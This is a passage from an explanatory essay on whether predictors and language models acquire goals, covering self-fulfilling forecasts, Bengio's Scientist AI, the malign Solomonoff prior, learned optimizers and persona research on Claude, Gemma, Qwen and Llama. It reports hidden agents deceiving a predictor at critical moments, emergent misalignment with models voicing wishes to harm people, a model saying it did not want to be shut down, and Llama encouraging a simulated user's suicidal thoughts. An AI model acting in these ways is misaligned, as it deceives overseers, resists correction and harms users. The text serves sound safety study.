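| Retraining on outcomes recorded after publication | Yes, but each round treats them as given | Any stable self-confirming forecast |
| Keeping the version with the lowest loss in use | Yes | Self-confirming forecasts with little uncertainty |
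| Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate published forecasts | Yes | Outcomes that are easy to predict |

With a fixed corpus the second term is zero, for the same reason as in the no-rollout argument about GPT-3. In the second row the forecast does affect the world, but training doesn't select for effects that lower the loss. The forecast's final value depends on where it starts. If the bank-run machine first forecasts a 5% chance of a run, runs happen 2% of the time and the forecast settles at 2%. If it starts at 20%, runs happen 70% of the time and the forecast settles there, with six times the loss.

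Retraining of this kind can still push the world in one direction. Suppose outcome B always happens when the machine forecasts it, and happens 1% of the time when the machine forecasts A instead. The machine forecasts B with a probability f equal to the frequency it saw in the previous round. The next frequency is

f′ = f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is higher than f every time. Starting from 1%, the machine forecasts B 64% of the time after 100 rounds and more than 99% of the time after 500, although nothing in its training rewarded this.

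In the last two rows of the table, a machine that has come through this selection may be best described as "publish whichever self-confirming forecast leaves the least uncertainty", which is a preference about outcomes. Neither a demonstrator nor a user supplied that preference, so it would belong to the predictor itself, unlike any goal found in the earlier cases.

One objection is that a machine can't exploit its influence without knowing about it. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, imagines a machine whose model of the world includes a seemingly accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify it as the machine itself. Such a machine would have no reason to plan around its own announcements. The same author's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, concedes that a vague belief in highly accurate predictors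 could be enough to produce self-fulfilling forecasts. Selection doesn't require even that belief. If each of the two versions of the bank-run machine were just a single number, the company would still keep the one whose number brings about the more predictable future.

### When the corpus contains the model's own text

Language models train on fixed corpora, but each new corpus contains more text that earlier models wrote or influenced. An argument from 2023 describes this in terms of active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain can reduce its prediction errors by changing its model of the world or by acting so that the world fits the model. Training changes a language model to fit its text, and the model's outputs also change the world of text, because people publish them, learn from them and repeat them.

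These effects reach the model only when developers train the next version, so the loop takes months or years to close. More frequent training and live access to the web would close it sooner. Suppose a model produces a good explanation of a formula, and many people learn it in conversations and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, training will strengthen that computation, because it now predicts more of the corpus. The argument treats the model and the world as a dynamical system in which each affects the other, and it does not assume that the model wants anything.

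The strength of the pull depends on how people respond. Suppose humans use a phrase at a fixed rate, a model overuses it, and 20% of each new corpus comes from the latest model. The next model will overuse the phrase by a fifth as much, and the one after that by a twenty-fifth. The overuse shrinks because human writing stays the same. A habit persists or grows only if people pick it up from the model, as they do with the explanation of the formula.

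The argument is right that deployment closes the loop, but it shows less about goals than the bank-run example does. Each training run treats its corpus as given, as in the second row of the table, so it will strengthen computations whose outputs have spread without favouring text that makes the world easier to predict. For the loop to produce that preference, developers would also have to choose between models by how well they predict text that the same models have influenced. The argument's proponents acknowledge that their further claim, that faster loops will make models more self-aware, is speculative.

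### Keeping a predictor out of its own forecasts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a powerful predictor designed to have no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. They accept that such a system could still influence the world through its answers, and that a system maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. The paper is a research plan that argues without equations, and it lists several safeguards:

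- Training adjusts only the system's internal parameters, to fit a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the world.
- Each question must have exactly one correct answer.
- Questions can ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once.
- The system starts afresh with every question and keeps no memory of earlier ones.

The first safeguard puts the system in the top row of the table, which removes the direct pressure towards influence, but only if the safeguard holds throughout development. If developers train several versions on fixed data and then release the one whose published forecasts did best, they bring the pressure back.

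Bengio and colleagues want each question to have only one correct answer, because a hidden agent could exploit any freedom to choose between answers. They worry mainly about questions that assume something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer fits. They would have the system reject such questions. This doesn't guarantee unique answers, because a consistent question can also have two correct answers, as the bank run shows.

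Asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast solves this problem. The probability of a run on the bank then has only one value, 2%. But that answer may be wrong if people do read the forecast. Suppose the machine gives a 70% probability that a different bank will fail if nobody sees the forecast. The central bank reads this and steps in, and the bank survives. The forecast may have been correct, but the outcome can't confirm it. One could check such forecasts by keeping a random sample of them sealed and scoring only those, though people may not want to leave warnings about important events unread.

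Bengio and colleagues also suggest having a second copy of the system estimate whether publishing an answer would do harm. This would catch the forecast that starts a bank run if the second copy can predict how depositors will react.

The safeguards so far deal with incentives, but a theory that fits the data might also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to work against this. Ten extra bits of agenda make a theory 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and computation spent on scheming cannot be used for prediction. However, a theory can offset that penalty by lowering its total log loss by ten bits, which is a tiny improvement over a large corpus. The calculation also assumes that the agenda is added to an otherwise complete theory, so it would not apply if the shortest theory of the data already contained an agent. Bengio and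 colleagues say this threat needs more research.

The remaining difficulty is how people would use Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking it for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because sampling plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximizing a reward. Decision Transformer does much the same when a user enters a high return. Bengio and colleagues also explain how someone could deliberately turn Scientist AI into an agent by including its outputs and new observations in the next question. The weights would not have to change, and the program that runs the loop could be very short.

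## Solomonoff's universal predictor: whether short descriptions favour agents

Bengio and colleagues expect a preference for short theories to keep hidden agendas out of a predictor. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this preference could instead introduce them, because the shortest theory that fits some data might contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the theory. His argument is about Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. A later argument applies similar reasoning to trained neural networks.

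### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every program that could have produced it so far. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, which is the probability of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the method as Occam's razor combined with Bayesian updating.

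Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only three programs fit it, with invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 bits | 16/16,384 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 0s for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1s for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The next bit is 0 with probability 17/18, or 94%. If it is 0, the third program is ruled out. The other two predict different values for the bit after that, which is 1 with probability 16/17.

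In general, let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that bit b comes next is M(xb)/M(x). Because the total includes every program, this predictor does nearly as well as the best of them. If some program of K bits gives the data a probability of μ(x), then M(x) is at least 2^−K μ(x), so

−log₂ M(x) ≤ K − log₂ μ(x).

The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds its rival's by at most K bits, however long the data.

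Nobody can compute M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general procedure identifies them all. But its definition takes one line and includes no preferred outcome. Judged by that definition, Solomonoff's predictor would be the ideal counterexample to the claim that competent policies have goals. Christiano argues, however, that the programs in the sum that defines M could contain goals of their own.

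### Agents inside a short program

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument with an example. Several programs could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning. The third may be the shortest, because a program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs, and the universe probably started in a simpler state than the Earth's present one. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

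The fourth program could distort the prediction in five steps:

1. A short program generates a world with simple laws.
2. Agents with preferences evolve there and gain control of much of it.
3. They discover that their laws are simple, and infer that Solomonoff predictors in other universes give their world a high weight.
4. They work out where a short program would read bits from their world, and make that place emit a copy of the data that some predictor is receiving.
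5. Once their world has gained weight by predicting accurately, they change the bits just before somebody makes an important decision.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life. The rule takes about 6 bytes in a suitable programming language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, because nobody knows of a pattern that small that produces intelligent life.

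A description that goes through another universe could be shorter than a direct one. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command must be typed ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Passing an ordinary Python program to the command "exec" takes 66, and the saving grows with longer programs. The shortest program therefore usually runs through ordinary Python and inherits any security flaws that ordinary Python has.

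For predictions, the direct program must specify the laws of our universe and locate one sensor in it. The agents' program must specify their world, and the agents must then pick our universe and our sensor from everything they could imitate. They can narrow the choice by imitating only data that affects important decisions, which is called the anthropic update. Xu suggests that they then need to consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions. That saves 30 to 40 bits, which is less than the 128 bits needed to specify their world.

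Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, thinks the saving could be larger. A direct program could just as easily have taken its data from inside a star or a random dust cloud, so it needs bits to specify a place with an observer. Agents interested only in decision-makers don't need most of those bits. The dispute is then about whether the agents' laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet and its predictor.

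Suppose the pointer in the direct program takes 300 bits. If specifying the agents' world takes 128 bits and choosing us from all decision-makers takes 150, the agents' program is 22 bits shorter than the direct one and has about 4 million times its weight. If choosing us takes 200 bits instead, the agents' program is 28 bits longer and has less than a hundred-millionth of the direct program's weight. Nobody can estimate these lengths to within 50 bits, so the argument shows that the agents' program could outweigh the direct one but gives little idea of how likely that is.

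### Whether the agents could succeed

A program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then deceives its user seems to need extra code for the deception. Bengio and colleagues relied on this in their argument against hidden agendas. Xu answers that the program only has to specify a world, and the agents who evolve there choose to deceive. If only one in a thousand such civilizations would do this, the deceptive prediction is still at a disadvantage of about 10 bits.

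Another reply relies on the bound on log loss, which limits the total loss but not when it occurs. According to this reply, every false prediction lowers the weight of the agents' world, so with enough data they should have no room left to interfere. With K = 1,000, however, the bound allows a hundred predictions that each give the truth a probability of 1/1,000, a loss of about 10 bits each, and they could all come at critical moments. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which a person will think for a year in a sealed room, and the users want to know now what that person will conclude. If they act on a false answer, the correction comes a year too late.

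The bound also assumes that a program could have generated the data. This assumption fails if the world responds to the predictor, because the predictor is uncomputable and no program can reproduce it. Published forecasts of bank runs caused a similar problem for Predict-O-Matic.

Critics also doubt that the agents could know what to write. In one version of the theory, a program writes its output on a separate tape that its inhabitants can't observe. A small machine might have 80 output instructions with three options each, so guessing all of them correctly takes 80 × log₂ 3, or about 127 bits. Defenders reply that the direct program faces the same problem, since hardly any set of output instructions reproduces what a particular camera records.

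*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that the agents live inside a computable program, so they can't calculate Solomonoff's weights or simulate anyone who does. This means they can influence the ideal predictor but don't understand it well enough to steer it. A practical approximation is something they could understand, by simulating people who use it. But they couldn't influence it, because a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe first is extremely slow.

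A commenter replied that one can steer a process without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what wins its trust without simulating the government. The post's author answered that approximations aren't always harmless. For instance, treating air as having no viscosity leaves out the thin layer around a wing that largely determines how the wing behaves. Both points seem fair, and nobody has formalized the argument in a way that would show which applies.

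Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without most of the theory. In his story, humans ask an honest oracle whether they will be glad in ten years that they went to war. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, and that whoever runs them would reward surrender, so it predicts that surrender will please the humans more. Matolcsi blames the request for a bare probability, which ignores how much more a decision matters outside a simulation. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from how a powerful reasoner thinks about simulations, and the preference for short programs is only one way of assigning the probabilities.

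Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it may give too much weight to strange explanations of its observations. But the argument works only if the agents' world is simple and produces intelligence quickly, and if the agents care about other universes, have plenty of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Wyeth guesses that the predictor "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" Matolcsi also doubts that any of this matters in the real world in the near future.

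### Limiting the running time

Real predictors have limited time, which makes simulated universes much less of a threat, though a mild limit might not be enough. The speed prior, which Xu considers as a remedy, penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, so a world that ran for 10^30 steps before its agents acted would be penalized by only about 100 bits. A hard cut-off is more effective because it stops the program long before any agents evolve.

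One commenter on Wyeth's post defends a version of Solomonoff induction with such a cut-off, which keeps a similar error bound relative to the best program that runs in the permitted time. Another objects that the cut-off also rules out a faithful simulation of our universe, so the winning program would be some efficient shortcut, possibly a smaller predictor with goals of its own. That predictor could wait for any length of time before making a false prediction.

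*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) raises a similar concern about learned optimizers in trained networks. It lists pressure to compress among the conditions that make training more likely to produce a network with an inner search. Difficult tasks call for complicated policies, but training tends to favour simple ones. A network can get complicated behaviour from a simple policy by storing a search procedure and an objective, then working out each response as needed. The internal objective may differ from the one the developers intended, provided that it led to good enough behaviour during training.

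### Whose objective a predictor needs

Suppose a railway has 1,000 stations, each with four neighbours, and two of its 2,000 links close for repairs each day. A neural network has to drive trains from any station to one depot. A table of the best next stop for every station and every pair of closures would take about 4 billion bits. A map of the links would take about 40,000 bits, and a route-finding program might take another 10,000. The shortest policy therefore probably includes the map, the route-finder and the depot, which is the network's objective.

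If the network is trained to predict where passengers will go next, it still benefits from the map and the route-finder, because passengers tend to take sensible routes. But each passenger has a different destination, so the network has to infer it from the journey so far. Compression therefore favours storing one search procedure and leaving its target open. A fixed destination preferred by the network itself would add bits and make the predictions worse.

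The compression argument therefore applies to predictors, but it supports the idea that they contain a search procedure more strongly than the idea that they contain a goal. The exception is when the agents that produced the data all had the same goal. Leela's chess network learned from a search that always played for checkmate, so it could store that goal permanently along with its look-ahead.

The case for search assumes that training prefers short programs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't measure program length. It repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss. A collection of partial rules can improve with each change, but half a search procedure may be useless, so training might never reach the complete one even if its code is short. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long it can search before producing each token.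 One critic of arguments from simplicity knows of no case in which anyone successfully predicted a trained network's behaviour from code length.

The small transformers that predicted five sources at once first learned five separate beliefs, although a joint belief would have been more accurate. This suggests that training sometimes favours compact solutions, but it is far from showing a general preference for the shortest program.

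### Searching for a better prediction

Some transformers seem to contain an inner search that minimises prediction error. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict sequences in which each item depends on earlier ones through a linear rule. The rule differs between sequences, so the network must infer it from the current one.

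In the simplest case, each number is w times the one before it. Given 8, 4, 2, the best w minimizes the total squared error

(4 − 8w)² + (2 − 4w)².

The answer is w = (8 × 4 + 4 × 2) / (8² + 4²) = 40/80 = 0.5, so the next number should be 1. A network could approach this answer by taking one step of gradient descent from w = 0 on half the squared error, which moves w to 40 times the step size. With a step size of 1/100, w becomes 0.4 and the prediction is 0.8.

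This method is sensitive to scale. For the sequence 80, 40, 20, the same step would set w to 40 and predict 800. Preconditioning corrects this by dividing by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 80 for the first sequence and 8,000 for the second, so both give w = 0.5.

Von Oswald and colleagues built a procedure of this kind by hand, with six steps of preconditioning followed by one step of gradient descent, and compared trained transformers with it. They used probes to look for the preconditioned inputs inside the trained networks. The probes became gradually more accurate from layer to layer, as one would expect if the layers carried out the steps in order. This is good evidence that the networks compute the same intermediate quantities, although a probe doesn't show how a network uses them.

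*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves a related result for a much simpler network. If the first items of the sequences satisfy a condition, training a one-layer linear transformer to predict the next item makes it carry out one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. This doesn't guarantee good predictions, because the network recovers the true distribution only if the data also satisfy a stronger condition.

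These networks fit the definition of a learned optimizer because they search for a value of w that scores well on an internal objective. But that objective is the error on numbers that have already appeared, and the procedure does not compare possible outputs by their effects. During a rollout, the network's own outputs join the sequence, and it fits w to them too. It does not choose those outputs to make the fit easier.

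So a learned optimizer need not have a goal about the world. But these results come from artificial sequences and small networks, and don't show what a large language model might search for.

### Simple behaviour that the data never rule out

A preference for short programs can also cause problems when none of the programs contains an agent. Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many possible models of a trusted demonstrator. Developers train a second system to earn reward and penalize it for departing from the imitator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A penalty using the same measure made the entropy-regularized agent copy Shannon's table.

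Suppose model A describes the demonstrator correctly. Model B is 30 bits longer and makes the same predictions as A until some unprecedented event, then predicts silence forever. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so B's weight stays at about a billionth (2^−30) of A's. After the event, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^−30 to 1,000 silent steps in a row.

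Suppose the real demonstrator would stay silent at any given step with a probability of 10%. A reward-seeking system that stays silent for 1,000 steps then pays the following penalties:

| Policy used for comparison | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator | 3,322 bits |
| The Bayesian imitator | At most about 30 bits |

A limit of 50 bits would forbid the silence in the first case and permit it in the second. The imitator would almost never fall silent on its own. The danger comes from a system that is rewarded for silence and can exploit the imitator's small remaining uncertainty. The goal comes from that system's reward, not from the imitator, which only fails to restrain the system.

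Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If B counts as plausible in the example, silence gets 10%, every other action gets zero, and the imitator asks for help 90% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the threshold for plausibility is low enough, this restrains the second system at least as strongly as the demonstrator's own policy would, because the imitator almost never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. However, people may have to keep answering requests for help, and there may be no policy that stays close to such a cautious imitator.

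### Evidence of a goal about the world

Finding a search inside a predictor wouldn't show that the predictor has a goal about the world. One would also need to know what the search is for, and whether that target belongs to the source being predicted.

Suppose the railway company uses the passenger forecasts to decide where to send trains, and somebody suspects that the network wants more trains to go to station Q. The strongest evidence would combine several findings:

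- The forecasts exaggerate demand for Q across passengers with many different destinations, in a way that the recorded journeys don't explain.
- When the company starts scheduling trains by a different rule, the errors change so that they still bring trains to Q.
- Researchers find a representation of Q inside the network, and replacing it with another station redirects the errors there.
- The errors persist when they make the forecasts less accurate.

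The last finding would be hard to obtain in familiar situations, because training tends to correct forecasting errors there. If 80% of passengers at a junction turn left and the network predicts 60%, the error adds an average of 0.13 bits to the loss per forecast, which gradient descent tends to reduce. A goal could survive more easily if it affected the output only in situations that were rare or absent in training, so accurate forecasts of ordinary journeys would be weak evidence that the network has no such goal.

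## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coin flip: goals after further training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chatbot models, made forecasting errors much like those that would point to a goal in the railway network. The researchers gave the model an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program that calculates how much toxic chemical to release into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message breaks off where the user would report the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

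In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice question was among the tasks the model favoured most, and the poisoning program among those it favoured least. To check that the result was systematic, Marks and colleagues paired five favoured tasks with five disfavoured ones and ran each pair twice, swapping which coin result led to which task, for 50 variants. Sonnet 4.5 gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the favoured task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

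Each pair of tasks is run twice, with heads and tails swapped the second time. Sonnet 4.5 changes its answer after the swap, so a mere bias towards the word "heads" can't explain its choices. Shannon's letter generator, by contrast, kept typing E after the owner of the electronic door reset it to open on Z.

The preference also makes the model a worse predictor. Counting only the two possible results, 88 to 1 amounts to a 98.9% probability of heads. If the coin is fair, the average log loss is

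0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 6.48 = 3.2 bits,

while a forecast of 50% loses 1 bit. Reports of coin flips in real text may not be perfectly fair, but the base model learned from such text and puts the two results close to even.

### Why it matters whose turn it is

A language model processes a conversation with a chatbot as a document with two speakers, the user and a character called the Assistant. Post-training adjusts the Assistant's replies. If the Assistant had refused to write the poisoning program, we could attribute the refusal to the character, just as we attribute a smuggler's plans to the smuggler and not to GPT-3. But here the model was writing the user's words, about a coin that the Assistant doesn't control. If its characters' goals didn't affect its predictions, a simulator would give heads and tails equal probability.

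The experiment doesn't show how general the preference is, because it concerns only one word at one point in the text. A general aversion to harmful text might explain much of the preference. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any dialogue, it always changed the subject immediately. The coin flip requires slightly more than such an aversion, because neither "heads" nor "tails" is harmful in itself, so the model has to connect the word with the task that would follow.

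After post-training, models still behave much like base models in most text outside a dialogue. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting that identifies a user's message. The model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and, instead of writing a poem, continued with the technical details found at the end of such files. If the model pursued its own goals in every setting, this output would presumably have shown more sign of them.

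### Five readings of the same result

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters during prediction training, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't claim to have invented the idea, and credit Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others. They are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in the finished system, and they describe a range of views:

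- On the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to its characters. A relaxed version allows small additions, such as a filter for sexual content.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to present, and this mechanism can serve an aim that none of the characters has.
- On the actor view, another human-like character is playing the Assistant and may let its own aims show.
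- On the narrative view, the model is writing a story about the Assistant, and the story can take a direction that the Assistant doesn't intend, such as gradual corruption.
- On the shoggoth view, which takes its name from a fictional alien monster, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system would deceive its users even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.

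Marks and colleagues explain the coin flip under the operating system, narrative and shoggoth views. The rows for the router and actor views, and the whole last column, extend their definitions:

| View | Why the coin favours the preferred task | What one would expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant's traits leak into other text, including the user's words | The preference fades in text that has little to do with the Assistant |
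| Router | A learned rule brings in an Assistant-like voice to finish the message | Effects close to what training rewarded, which break down in unfamiliar settings |
| Actor | The character who plays the Assistant also writes the user's part and bends it | The same human-like aims in several roles |
| Narrative | The model predicts stories in which events go the Assistant's way | Luck and other people's choices favour the Assistant too |
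| Shoggoth | The model has preferences that match the Assistant's | The same preferences in all kinds of text, and perhaps others that the Assistant lacks |

The strict operating system view, on which the model is still a pure predictor after post-training, predicts a fair coin. So does the view that the model is like an actor who always portrays each part faithfully. The coin flip counts against both, and the notebook file counts against a strong shoggoth view. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations do much to decide between the remaining views.

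Leakage has some independent support. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognize when they are generating the text in front of them. It traces this ability to the Assistant's probabilities, which carry information about whether the model wrote a passage even when the passage appears out of context. If the network also uses these probabilities when generating another speaker's words, the Assistant's preferences could plausibly affect those words.

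### Why reusing a character is cheap

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters, as it did with AlphaZero. Marks and colleagues nevertheless expect the goals of a post-trained language model to come mostly from its characters, for three reasons:

1. Prediction training has already built machinery for simulating agents with many different aims, and that machinery can take on a new aim easily.
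2. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues, and it rewards replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly give.
3. Training tends to adapt what is already there. Evolution likewise turned one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers, and didn't grow a second set from scratch.

The railway example shows the same point in terms of description length. The network that predicted passengers stored one route-finder and left the destination unspecified, and post-training in effect specifies it. At Chinchilla's rate of 0.66 bits per character, a 10,000-character description of the Assistant takes about 6,600 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. A second, separate planner would very likely take far more than a kilobyte.

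One objection to the earlier argument was that gradient descent doesn't measure program length. That objection is weaker here, because gradient descent starts from weights that already simulate characters and only has to change them slightly. Still, nobody has measured how strong this tendency is, and Marks and colleagues call it only likely.

If they are right, the shortest known description of Sonnet 4.5's policy is a predictor plus a specification of one character, the Assistant. This description includes the Assistant's goals, among them a preference for dice problems over poisoning programs. In GPT-3, one prompt introduces the smuggler and another removes him, but post-training has stored the Assistant in Sonnet 4.5's weights. The Assistant therefore appears in nearly every conversation and, as the coin flip shows, sometimes affects text that it isn't supposed to be writing.

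### Evidence that training selects characters

Marks and colleagues predict that training on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. The training examples were simple programming tasks in which a user supplied an unfinished program and the reply added a few lines with a security flaw. A model trained on these examples began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to programming.

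Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being careful, 1.5% to it being careless and 0.5% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a careful programmer inserts an unrequested flaw in 0.1% of tasks, a careless one in 5% and a malicious one in 20%.

| Flawed examples seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
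|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 4.5% | 95.5% |

Somebody who sabotages code is also more likely to talk about harming people, so the change spreads to other topics. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three programmers would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly change. This is consistent with experiments in which researchers changed the training prompts to explicitly request insecure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

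One critic objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers with no ill intent, so a model that stayed friendly could also have counted as a success. The objection has some force, because if the careless programmer in the example inserted flaws as often as the malicious one, the probability of malice would never rise above 25%. Defenders replied that the flaws in the data look far worse than ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples give every user of the computer full access to a file for no reason. They also pointed out that the claim concerns an increase over the original model, since openly malicious replies remain rare after the training. This second reply is reasonable, but it suggests that training follows Bayes' rule roughly at most. Strict updating on many such examples would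 make one character almost certain, and most replies would be malicious unless that character showed malice only occasionally.

Other results are harder to explain in two opposite ways. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), the training text consisted only of third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up traits from the characters who resembled it. In one example output, it said it did not want to be shut down. A model can therefore acquire such a preference from fiction, without being rewarded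 for it.

Researchers have also looked for the selected characters inside the network. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o that Marks and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues searched for features that became more active after training had made the model misaligned. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text, which suggests that the new training drew on a type of character already represented in the model.

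### Locating the Assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a large number of characters inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five instructions for eliciting each one.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether the answers really expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
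3. They averaged the network's internal activity over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role.
4. They looked for the directions along which these lists differed most.

The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Fantastical roles such as bards and ghosts lie at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The Assistant's ordinary answers lie 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, they lie somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" that runs from the average role to the ordinary Assistant.

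A comparison of Gemma with its base model found nearly identical directions in both, which supports the idea that post-training moves the model within an existing range of characters. The base model was reading answers that the post-trained model had written, which slightly weakens this evidence. The comparison shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in the same way, but not that it would portray them the same way itself. The directions also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chats, so they leave out much of what the network computes.

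Shifting a model's activity away from the Assistant end of the axis made it more willing to claim another identity. Some conversations cause the same shift on their own, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users or questions about the model's own workings. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within its normal range on the axis reduced such behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. If so, the Assistant's preferences persist more than those of a character in a single GPT-3 story, but less than one would expect of an agent's own goals.

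In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) take research of this kind to bear on who or what would have the beliefs and desires that people attribute to chatbots. One candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Based on the evidence about personas, they add two others, both of which depend on the character the model has adopted.

### What the character leaves unexplained

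Some features of a post-trained model come from post-training rather than prediction training. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons that found features specific to post-trained models, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Many relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the formatting of a dialogue. These features count against the view that such a model is still purely a predictor. But their small share is weak evidence about whether the model has gained a goal, because a goal can be as compact as the test for checkmate. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that existing methods may find reused features more easily than new ones.

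In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a character contributes to individual choices. They took 40 short stories and drama scripts, stopped each one 50% to 70% of the way through, and had six recent language models play the characters from there. At every choice with consequences, they had the model choose again without the character's personality and motives, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model sorted the actions into five levels of force: yield, hold, press on, oppose openly, and cross a line by means such as threats, theft or deception.

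They describe the model's policy as a product,

π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h),

where c is the character, h is the story so far, q is how strongly the character calls for action a, and w is the model's own willingness to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruthless character calls for crossing a line with weight 0.6, opposing with 0.3 and holding with 0.1, while the model's willingness is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The character then crosses the line only 26% of the time and merely opposes 52% of the time. For a neutral simulator, w would be the same for every action and the character would cross the line 60% of the time.

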